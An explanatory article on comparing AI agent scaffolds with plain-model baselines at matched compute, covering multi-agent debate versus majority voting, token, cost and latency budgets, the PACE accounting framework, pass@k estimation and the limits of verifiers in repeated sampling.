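# Fair baselines and equal compute when comparing AI agent scaffolds

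## What is being compared when a scaffold is said to beat a plain model?

A scaffold is the software that surrounds a language model and turns its outputs into a working system. It includes the prompts, the tools the model may use, the loop that decides what happens next, and any memory or additional copies of the model. To support a new scaffold, developers usually run it on a set of test problems, run the same model without it on the same problems as a baseline, and report the difference in accuracy. How they built the baseline heavily affects what a reader can learn from that difference.

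Multi-agent debate is a good example. In this scaffold several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, answer again, and finally settle the matter by majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested it with five copies of a small open model. They used two such models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on seven question sets that run from arithmetic to medical exams, which makes 14 pairs of model and question set. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a paper that re-examines published studies of this sort, averaged the results over the 14 pairs:

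| System | Model calls per question | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.670 |
| Debate: five first answers, two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 15 | 0.715 |
| Vote over the five first answers, no discussion | 5 | 0.747 |

Debate among agents scores higher than a single answer but lower than a vote over the answers the agents gave before reading each other's. The debate has to produce those initial answers anyway, so whoever runs it could take the vote and skip the remaining rounds. On both models, five-round debates scored even lower than two-round debates.

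Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 pairs, lost in seven and tied in one. Almost all of its average deficit comes from the two mathematical question sets, arithmetic and the school word problems of GSM8K. On the other ten pairs, the averages for debate and the vote are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. The safer reading is that discussion did harm in mathematics and added nothing, on average, elsewhere. The models are small and now old, but Choi and colleagues repeated the test with three copies of the larger GPT-4 on four of the question sets, and two rounds of debate scored within one point of the vote on each.

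### Calls, tokens and chance

In a language model call, a program sends the model text, called the prompt, and the model sends text back. Models read and write text in units called tokens. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English for the company's Claude models. Some models also write out their working before the answer, in thinking tokens that count as output. The computation used for a call is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model.

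A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. For example, if there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has an 88% chance of being drawn at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1, and 62% at temperature 2.

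Users cannot always remove randomness from a model's answers. Real Python notes that even a temperature of zero does not make results fully repeatable, and that Anthropic's API rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A single answer is therefore a sample from the answers the model might have given. Choi and colleagues relied on this variation in their debate experiment, setting the temperature to 1.0 so that five copies of the same model would disagree.

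"The plain model" can therefore mean quite different systems. It may answer once, or it may answer five times, with a fixed rule returning the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. Both versions count as plain for this comparison because no answer draws on another and no further model call chooses among them. They had very different accuracies in the table above.

### A scaffold at work

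A scaffold for fixing software bugs, for example, is a program that gives the model a description of the bug and the relevant files, and asks for a corrected version. The model can only write text, so the program puts that text into the files and runs the project's unit tests, which are small checks that the code behaves as it should. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the prompt and calls the model again. It stops when every test passes or after a set number of calls, say ten.

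The loop differs from a single plain answer in several ways. The model gets up to ten tries, and its prompt grows with each failure, so later calls take more compute than early ones. It also has a verifier, which judges an answer without being given the solution; here, the verifier is the set of tests. A plain model could use the tests too, by writing ten independent corrections and having the program keep whichever one passes. If the loop does better than one plain answer, we can't tell from that alone whether the error messages helped or whether ten tries and a set of tests would have been enough.

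Developers often call a coding agent's scaffold its harness, though they use the terms loosely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) responds to this confusion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the more important point that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness working together, so a published score for a coding agent applies to the combination.

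### How to read a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the tasks are real bug reports from Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. Differences between scores are given in percentage points, so an increase from 0.670 to 0.715 is 4.5 percentage points, or 6.7 per cent of the starting score.

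Any such score is an estimate, because the tasks are a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have written. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions with fresh samples, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ tasks, *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial problems, uses the common approximation

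$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The intervals are often wider than people expect. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of one open model, gpt-oss, on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Different prompts and temperatures gave average scores between 74% and 80%, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference among them. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an interval of nearly six points either side of a 77% score on 198 questions.

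The same check helps with the debate results. On the formal logic questions, Qwen agents got 70 of 126 right after debating and 68 by voting, a lead of two questions that a rerun could easily reverse. On arithmetic they got 76 of 100 right after debating and 99 by voting. Chance in the choice of questions does not plausibly explain a gap of 23. (When both systems answer the same questions, the better tool is an interval for the difference itself, worked out question by question. It is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.)

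The model's own sampling is a second source of noise, and an interval for one kind of noise may not cover the other. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark on which each model attempts about 100 tasks five times, reports a separate interval for each. One estimates how far a score would move on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks, and the other estimates how far it would move if the same model attempted the same tasks again. A narrow run-to-run interval shows that a scaffold's result repeats on those tasks, but not that it would hold on others.

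### Splitting the gain

Suppose now that the gain is real and no accident of sampling. It still mixes what the scaffold's design contributes with what its extra spending would have bought anyway. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two with a piece of bookkeeping. Write $p_S$ for the accuracy of the scaffold, $p_1$ for the accuracy of one plain answer, and $f(B)$ for the best accuracy that any plain use of the model could reach on the scaffold's budget $B$. Then

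$$p_S - p_1 = \big[\,p_S - f(B)\,\big] + \big[\,f(B) - p_1\,\big].$$

The observed gain equals the scaffold's lead over the best plain model at the same budget, plus that plain model's lead over one plain answer. The equation holds for any value of $f(B)$, because the right-hand side subtracts it and then adds it back. The last bracket does not include the scaffold. A paper that compares its scaffold only with a single answer reports the sum, which can be well above zero even when the scaffold does worse than the best plain model at the same budget.

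Nobody can measure $f(B)$ directly, since that would mean trying every plain way of spending the budget. Researchers put in the best plain system they have actually run. For debate, the vote over five answers serves, and the figures come out as

$$+0.045 = -0.031 + 0.076.$$

(Subtracting the rounded averages in the table gives −0.032 and 0.077 instead, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took the differences before rounding.) The vote that stands in for the best plain system used five calls, while debate used fifteen. This strengthens the conclusion here, because the best plain system on fifteen calls is by definition no worse than the vote on five. Leaving sampling error aside, the debate's own share is therefore −0.031 or lower. If the five-call vote had lost, the result would have shown little, because a plain model with all fifteen calls might have caught up.

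The equation cannot identify a cause. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls it an accounting identity and "not causal identification". Any difference between the two systems ends up in the scaffold's bracket, even if it has nothing to do with the scaffold's design. Choi and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, where a program has to find the final answer in the text each agent writes. When they used the method of an earlier debate study, Qwen scored 0.662 with one answer, 0.670 with the vote and 0.753 with debate. When they had agents state the final answer in a fixed format that the program could read reliably, the scores became 0.871, 0.940 and 0.887. Debate went from eight points ahead of the vote to five points behind, and the identity held both times. Part of debate's apparent advantage in the first test probably came from tidier formatting rather than from discussion.

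Choi and colleagues propose a mathematical model of the mechanism behind debate. Each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer and picks its response at random, in proportion to the tallies. After reading its peers' answers, it adds one to the tally for each answer it saw, right or wrong. If the agents start out alike and all read one another, a round of debate leaves an agent's chance of being right unchanged on average, although individual discussions drift towards the truth or away from it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that a vote among agents that copy each other tends towards the accuracy of a single draw, which would explain how a debate can end up less accurate than the vote it began with. The weak point of Choi and colleagues' account is its assumption that agents give every answer equal weight. An agent that could tell a sound argument from a poor one would weight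 them differently, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models can do this.

### Four confounds and three audiences

A confound is a difference between two systems, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. Four confounds recur in comparisons of scaffolds.

The scaffold may use more compute. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that stops to report its difficulties used more tokens than the baseline in every comparison on two benchmarks. The scaffold may also make more attempts, which raises the odds that at least one is right even if nothing else in the design helps. Its developers may have tuned it more, adjusting their own prompts until the score rose but running the baseline unchanged. The choice of tasks may also favour one side. For example, leaving out the two mathematical question sets would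 erase debate's deficit against the vote.

Which of these does the most harm depends on the reader. Researchers want to know whether an idea, such as discussion or self-correction, works and deserves further study, so a gain that comes from extra spending misleads them about what to study. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl, Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish model developers, who use evaluations to improve their models, from the programmers who use them to choose a system for a product, and argue that these buyers need to see costs in dollars. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they found that calling a model several times could outperform elaborate agents at much lower cost. A buyer who had only compared the agents' accuracy with that of a single call would have overpaid.

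Safety evaluators want to know what a model could do when used skillfully, so they worry about the opposite error, underestimating it. A weak scaffold or a careless baseline makes a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform as well as it can. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. An evaluator who tested the model only under low elicitation would have underestimated its score by nearly half.

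## What should be held equal: tokens, money, calls or time?

To compare a scaffold with a plain model on a matched budget, researchers have to choose the budget's unit. Two systems can use the same amount by one measure and very different amounts by another.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore proposes logging six resources for each system, in a framework called PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation):

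| Resource | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Working that the model writes before its answers, over all calls |
| Total tokens | Input and output of every call, including instructions and repeated message histories |
| Money | The provider's charge in dollars |
| Latency | Either the durations of all calls added up, or the wait from question to answer |
| Independent samples | Attempts made without sight of one another and then combined |
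| Tools and verifiers | Uses of compilers, unit tests, search engines and other outside programs |

PACE compares the six resources one at a time and never adds them together. Real systems can't match on all six at once, so researchers should name the resources they will match before they see any results. They also label each resource "controlled" if both systems had the same budget or ceiling, "approximately matched" if the systems stayed within a stated tolerance, "unmatched" if researchers measured it but let it differ, or "unreported" if they left it out. An unreported resource stays blank in the record, because a zero would suggest that the system used none of it.

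### Thinking, output and total tokens

Thinking tokens look like the natural unit for comparing how much two systems reason. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) used them to compare single agents with five kinds of multi-agent system on questions that require linking several facts. Some of the models were from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, where the user requests a thinking budget that Google's documentation describes as a guide, not a hard limit.

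An agent can use far fewer thinking tokens than requested. On one question set, Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 thinking tokens from a single Gemini-2.5-Flash agent, and the API reported an average of 1,687. The visible thinking text came to about 359 tokens, barely more than the 354 when they requested 1,000. The API may count reasoning that it doesn't show.

Small budgets, by contrast, could be exceeded. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 thinking tokens from Gemini-2.5-Pro on FRAMES, another of their question sets, the single agent reported using 84. A multi-agent pipeline given the same request reported 281, and scored 0.654 against the single agent's 0.368. At 1,000 requested tokens, the single agent reported slightly more thinking than the pipeline, and the two scored 0.680 and 0.670. Much of the pipeline's lead at the smaller budget may therefore have come from overspending. Sajjadi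 Mohammadabadi classes thinking tokens in this study as controlled, but for the Gemini models Tran and Kiela could control only how many they requested.

Prompting a model to think more is no more dependable. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a small Llama model used fewer tokens per question when told to reason at length (1,120) than without that instruction (1,172).

Output tokens are easier to meter. They include thinking, final answers, tool requests and any messages between agents. Yang and Shi (2026) chose this unit for their study of customer service agents, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* When they checked their meter on a Gemini model, thinking made up 82% of the output. About 7% of calls came back without a breakdown into thinking and other text, so a meter that counted only thinking would have missed them.

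Both units fail to count the text an agent reads. An agent can take in pages of messages from other agents, yet only its reply counts towards the budget. This favours multi-agent systems and any other scaffold that passes a lot of text around.

Total tokens include what the model reads, but they can give it too much weight. A model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the program usually resends the instructions and the conversation so far each time. If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long and the agent makes 20 calls, they add 40,000 tokens to the total. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. They concluded that matching total tokens would mostly penalise a multi-agent system for duplicated prompts, which would favour the single agent. The ratio also depends on the model, and was about 17 to 1 in a later run with a model that writes out its thinking.

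The choice of unit can change which method scores higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate among five copies of the small Llama model on exam questions and compared it with votes over independent samples. The debate scored 1.5 percentage points lower when total tokens were equal and 0.2 points higher when output tokens were equal. Both differences are well within sampling error, so neither shows that one method is better, but a paper that reported only one of them could still mislead readers.

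### Money and the cache

Buyers care about cost in dollars. Measuring in dollars weights input and output tokens by their prices and allows comparisons between systems built on different models. But it ties the result to one provider's price list on one date. If the provider halves its input price, a scaffold that reads a lot becomes cheaper even though its design hasn't changed.

Caching also makes costs harder to calculate. When successive calls begin with the same text, a provider can store its processed form and charge less for reusing it. Yang and Shi found that pricing all input at the full rate would have overstated their Gemini agent's cost by 42%. Their meter, which priced cached and uncached input separately, recorded \$6.87 against a bill of \$6.86.

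Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that researchers whose systems use caching may also report a weighted token count,

$$C = C_{\text{uncached}} + \alpha_{\text{cache}}\,C_{\text{cached}} + \alpha_{\text{out}}\,C_{\text{out}},$$

where the first two terms are input, the last is output, and the weights α reflect prices. Suppose that cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input, and output five times as much. An agent that reads 57 tokens for each one it writes then costs 62 units per output token with no caching, but about 16 if nine-tenths of its input comes from the cache.

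Ignoring the discount therefore overstates the cost of whichever system rereads the most text, which is often the scaffold. The discount should also apply to the plain model, since 20 samples of one question share the same prompt. PACE still requires the raw counts, because a discount lowers the bill without changing the amount of text in the model's context.

### Calls, samples, time and arithmetic

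Counting calls is simple, but it treats a short call and a long one as equal. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate, the average call used about 1,305 tokens because agents had to read each other's messages, while an independent sample used 874. With fifteen calls on each side, the debate would have used about 50% more tokens than the vote over independent samples.

The number of samples is an even less accurate measure of compute. A five-agent debate counts the same as a five-sample vote, however many rounds the debate runs. When agents use tools, a single sample may also contain many calls. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested agents that alternate between writing a thought, taking an action such as a search, and reading the result. One attempt at a question averaged 9,162 tokens on HotPotQA, which requires searching for facts, and 3,720 on GSM8K,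 which tests school mathematics. Three attempts per question would therefore use about 2.5 times as many tokens on HotPotQA as on GSM8K.

Elapsed time depends on which calls can run at once. If every call takes ten seconds, fifteen independent samples sent together come back in ten seconds, while a debate of five agents over three rounds takes thirty, because each round has to wait for the one before. If the provider accepts only one call at a time, both take 150 seconds. When calls run in parallel, measuring elapsed time would favour the samples, while adding up the call durations would favour the debate by hiding its longer wait. Researchers have little evidence on latency. None of the nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited controlled it, and Simhadri left it out of the main comparisons because the logs didn't record it consistently.

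FLOPs, or floating-point operations, count the arithmetic chips perform. A common approximation is two operations per model parameter for each token processed. When both systems use the same model, FLOPs are roughly proportional to total tokens, excluding cached ones, and have much the same bias as token counts against systems that reread text. FLOPs are more useful for comparing models of different sizes, but many companies don't publish the sizes of their commercial models, so outsiders can't calculate FLOPs for them. PACE treats FLOPs as a proxy for compute and keeps them separate from dollars.

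### A verifier can be worth more than tokens

Matching tokens does little to make a comparison fair if only one system has a decisive tool. In an audit, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a system that human experts designed and equipped with specialised tools. It scored 96.5% on the SMFR benchmark, against 57.0% for a vote over five samples from a model without those tools. The audit attributes the lead to the tools, and the comparison can't show whether dividing the work among agents added anything.

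An experiment can also use a verifier that its budget doesn't count. One of Simhadri's agents follows Reflexion, a method in which the agent criticises a failed attempt and tries again. Simhadri let it make up to seven attempts and stopped it as soon as its answer matched the known solution. That check uses no tokens, and nobody could run it in real use, where the solution is unknown. Simhadri warns that the agent's accuracy is therefore optimistic and its token use a lower bound. A fair baseline would be a plain model that also gets up to seven attempts and the same signal to stop.

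### Ways of enforcing a budget

After choosing a unit, researchers still have to decide how to apply the limit. The simplest way is a cap per question. Yang and Shi note that Wang and colleagues (2024) capped input plus output tokens this way. A cap doesn't make every system use the same amount, so it favours systems that use their whole allowance. Tran and Kiela also set caps, and their systems used very different amounts. With a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, a single agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 on FRAMES. The same model used 4,061 in a debate and 5,571 in an ensemble, where several workers answer and a judge picks the best.

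Tran and Kiela also divided the budget among the agents, so four workers each received a quarter. This tends to favour the single agent, because a worker that finishes early can't pass its unused tokens to one that needs them, and small shares may cut the reasoning short.

Other researchers match average compute use. According to Yang and Shi, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported matching systems at a mean of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, with equal limits on iterations. The single agent still took 7.2 turns on average and the centralised multi-agent system 27.7. Matching the average favours a system that can use less compute on easy questions and more on hard ones. For systems whose compute use varies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a stricter match, in which the plain model keeps drawing samples on each question until it has used as much compute as the scaffold did on that question.

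Yang and Shi enforced a shared token limit for each episode, which is one complete conversation with a simulated customer. They first ran the single agent without one and took the 75th percentile of its output tokens, which was 27,477 for gpt-5-mini on airline tasks. They gave the multi-agent system four times that amount, or 109,908 tokens. Four was the smallest whole multiple that would not have cut off any single-agent episode in the calibration runs.

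All the agents shared this token budget. Before each call, the program capped the reply at 27,477 tokens or the remaining budget, whichever was smaller, and afterwards it subtracted the tokens actually used. When the budget ran low, the program instructed the agents to wrap up, and when too little remained for a typical call, it ended the conversation.

A shared budget gives a multi-agent system more room than fixed shares do, since any agent can use what the others leave. The limit was also generous. Across the 13 pairs of model and task domain that passed the study's mechanical checks, the multi-agent system's median spending was 2.8 to 6.1 times the single agent's. But the limit still cut off between 15% and 68% of the multi-agent system's conversations in those pairs, while the single agent had no limit. The protocol therefore favours the multi-agent system on the amount spent, but favours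 the single agent by never cutting it off. Limits can also be enforced incompletely. For one model outside those 13 pairs, the hosting service applied the per-call limit only to visible text and let hidden thinking exceed it.

The least intrusive method is to let every system run freely and record afterwards what resources it used. This favours systems that use more if readers look only at accuracy. Simhadri counted all tokens, including the text that tools returned, and used the logs to plot correct answers against total token budget. Each curve adds up a method's questions starting with those that used the fewest tokens. Nobody knows that order in advance, so the curves are optimistic, especially for methods whose token use varies widely between questions. They also can't show how an agent would have behaved if it had known its budget.

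### When the budgets don't match exactly

Exact equality is often unnecessary, because the right baseline depends on the claim. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's directional rule, crediting a scaffold with a gain requires a baseline that used at least as much compute as the scaffold. A baseline that used no more is enough to rule out a gain.

If a plain baseline with accuracy $p_0$ spent no more than the scaffold's budget $B$, the best plain accuracy on that budget, $f(B)$, is at least $p_0$, so

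$$p_S - f(B) \;\leq\; p_S - p_0.$$

A baseline that does at least as well as the scaffold therefore rules out a gain, so the five-answer vote could count as evidence against the fifteen-call debate.

Crediting a gain is harder, because even if a scaffold beats a baseline that spent more, some other plain use of the model might do better. Many published results fall between the two conditions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit classes 109 of its 516 multi-agent configurations as undetermined because they beat only baselines that had spent less or whose costs the studies did not report separately.

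The rule applies only to the resources that researchers chose to match. A vote that uses as many total tokens as a debate may still differ from it in price or waiting time. The rule also concerns true accuracies, so a one-point lead on a small test set does not prove that the baseline is better.

### How many samples equal one debate?

To credit a debate with a gain on total tokens, a researcher needs to know how many independent samples would cost as much. Let one sample use a prompt of $c$ tokens and a completion, the text the model writes, of $\ell$ tokens. Suppose that $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, counting their first answers as a round. They make $KT$ calls, and the original prompts and completions cost

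$$KT(c+\ell).$$

In each of the $T-1$ later rounds, every agent also reads the latest messages from the $K-1$ others. If each message is $\ell$ tokens long, this adds

$$(T-1)K(K-1)\ell.$$

Adding the two costs and dividing by the cost of one sample, $c+\ell$, gives the equivalent number of samples:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}.$$

Here $r$ is the completion's share of one sample's tokens. For five agents and three rounds, the formula becomes $15 + 40r$. If a sample has 800 prompt tokens and 200 completion tokens, $r$ is 0.2 and the debate uses as many tokens as 23 samples. Reading other agents' messages accounts for eight of those 23. If agents instead reread all the messages from every earlier round, including their own, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of the formula gives 30 samples.

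In the Llama experiment, a debate of this size used 19,571 tokens per question, equal to about 22 samples at 874 tokens each. The original pool had only 16 samples, so comparing the debate with it could rule out a gain at equal total tokens but could not establish one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later drew eight more samples, enough to match the debate's total token use.

Although 23 is close to 22, this doesn't confirm the formula, because the value of 0.2 for $r$ was only an example. The debate's logs suggest that $r$ was higher. Its fifteen calls produced 6,321 tokens, or about 421 each. If the independent samples were of similar length, $r$ was about 0.48 and the formula gives 34 samples. The difference from 22 may arise because agents passed on only part of what they wrote, or because the server left cached prompt tokens out of its count, a risk that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mentions. If the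 server did leave them out, the debate used more tokens than the log shows, and a comparison with 22 samples would be too weak to show a gain from debate. The formula is useful for planning how many samples to draw, but the comparison should use token counts taken from the text of every call.

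## How well does a plain model do when it may answer many times?

Once researchers know how many samples a budget allows, they have to decide how the plain model will use them. The general method is best-of-n, in which a program sends the same prompt $n$ times and a selector keeps one of the $n$ independent answers. The selector might be a set of unit tests, a second model that scores answers, or a count of which answer came up most often. Self-consistency, the vote in the debate experiment, is best-of-n with a count as the selector. Pass@k is the score a best-of-k system would get if its selector always found a correct answer when there was one.

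### The chance that at least one attempt is right

Kulal and colleagues scored programs by pass@k in 2019, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) developed a better way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval. Their best version solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems.

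The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ samples per problem and see whether any is right, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ samples per problem instead and counted the number $c$ that were right. They then calculated how often a random choice of $k$ from those $n$ would include a right one. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible choices, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong answers, so for each problem

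$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose that two of ten samples for a problem are right and $k$ is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 miss both right ones, so the estimated chance of getting at least one right answer in five is 78%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems. Calculating $1 - 0.8^5$ from the observed success rate of 20% gives 67%, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average. The observed rate can be above or below the true one, and an overestimate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

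Averaging the success rate over tasks causes a bigger error. If a model has a 20% chance on every task, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, its average is still 20%, but pass@10 is only about 50%, because it solves nearly all of the first half and none of the second. Researchers therefore can't predict the results of repeated sampling from an average single-attempt score, and need the success rate on each task.

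In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, often kept rising as the number of answers grew by several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug-fixing tasks, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five DeepSeek attempts also covered more tasks than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29.6% against 26.7%, for about a fifth of the price.

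Each attempt was a full agent run with tools for searching and editing files, so the model was plain only in the sense that no attempt drew on another. The 56% and 29.6% figures also depend on using the benchmark's own grading tests to pick out the working patch. A system that has to submit one patch doesn't have those tests, so a user might not receive a working patch even when the model produces one. On 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same patch, which lets some bad patches pass by luck, although Brown and colleagues got similar results after excluding those problems.

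### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They used worked examples to prompt a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and took a vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, and 74.4% with the vote. Weighting each vote by its response's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference (74.1%).

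A gain of that size can change the result of a comparison. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of published studies, multi-agent systems beat a greedy answer in 123 comparisons that also had a sampled baseline. In 53 of those, they had no lead over the sampled baseline or scored below it.

Voting works by exaggerating the model's preferences. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A five-way vote succeeds if at least three samples are right, which has probability

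$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote succeeds 32% of the time. Larger votes push both success rates further from 50%. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common, so a vote can succeed even on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each science question in GPQA-Diamond. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, counting any drop, however small. Qwen lost 47 points on its worst question and gained more than 60 on a few others. Both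 models usually answered wrongly even without voting, so a more accurate model should lose on fewer questions. Bahuguna also tried using the agreement among the first eight samples to decide which questions needed a full vote. Overall accuracy was within 0.2 points of that from a full vote on every question.

### What the selector recovers

Take one task that a model gets right 20% of the time, and draw ten answers. The chance of ending up with a right one depends heavily on the selector:

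| Selector | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 20% |
| Perfect selector | 89% |
| Verifier that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones; the program returns the first answer accepted | 69% |
| Vote, if every wrong answer is different | 65% |
| Vote, if every wrong answer is the same | 2% |

The two votes use the same model with the same accuracy and differ only in whether its mistakes coincide. Ties are broken at random.

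The verifier has a ceiling that more samples can't lift. On each draw there is a 20% chance of a right answer, which it accepts, and an 8% chance of a wrong answer that it also accepts. Accepted answers are therefore right $0.20/0.28$, or 71%, of the time. After ten draws the verifier has accepted something in 96% of cases. Further draws raise that figure towards 100%, but the accepted answer is still right only 71% of the time. In general, if the model is right with probability $p$ and the verifier accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and all the right ones, the ceiling is

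$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

The ceiling is far lower on hard tasks. When the model's success rate is 2%, only 17% of the answers that the same verifier accepts are correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling in real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They selected programs that passed HumanEval's original unit tests, then checked them with HumanEval+'s much larger test set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Several models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the case for the cheap retry baselines that Kapoor and Stroebl had earlier reported on the same benchmark.

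They also asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong program does harm. When they set that harm at four times the benefit of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation cost nothing. The models pass easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm was set lower, the best number was much higher for some models.

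A proof checker avoids the problem because it accepts no wrong proofs, so a system that uses one can reach its pass@k score. Many tasks, however, have no tests. When Chen and colleagues picked from the 100 samples without running tests, they chose the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. This scored 44.5%, against 77.5% with a perfect selector.

The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can widen as samples accumulate. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and selected answers by vote and with a reward model, which is trained to score them. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the selection method that improved most only went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Most of the extra coverage came from right answers that appeared too rarely to win a vote.

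### Has voting stopped helping?

Voting was developed for models that made frequent and varied mistakes. Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that voting has become wasteful with stronger models. On HotpotQA, voting over 20 answers from Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.4 points higher than a single answer and used about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Flash-Lite did best on MATH-500 with about ten answers, and its score fell slightly with more than 15.

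These results are weaker evidence than they look. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question. A second model call chose the most consistent answer, so the experiment didn't test a plain vote count. Pro had almost solved the test already, which left it little room to improve, and its gain of 1.6 points removed four-fifths of its errors.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that an eight-way vote on MATH-500 gained 1.1 points on average for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models that answered without a long chain of reasoning. The reasoning models started much closer to 100%, so they had less room to improve. Voting fixed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the four other benchmarks, it fixed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models'.

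Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi compared the two modes. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. A vote can't discard matching errors. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi also ran 280 tests of votes weighted by signs of confidence, such as token probabilities or response length, and none significantly beat a plain count. A simple vote is therefore a reasonable baseline for reasoning models, at least with eight samples.

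On harder questions, a majority vote still misses some correct answers that the model produces. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 problems from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 responses averaged 78.4% accuracy, while at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7% of cases. In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the responses was right, so even a perfect selector could not have corrected the result.

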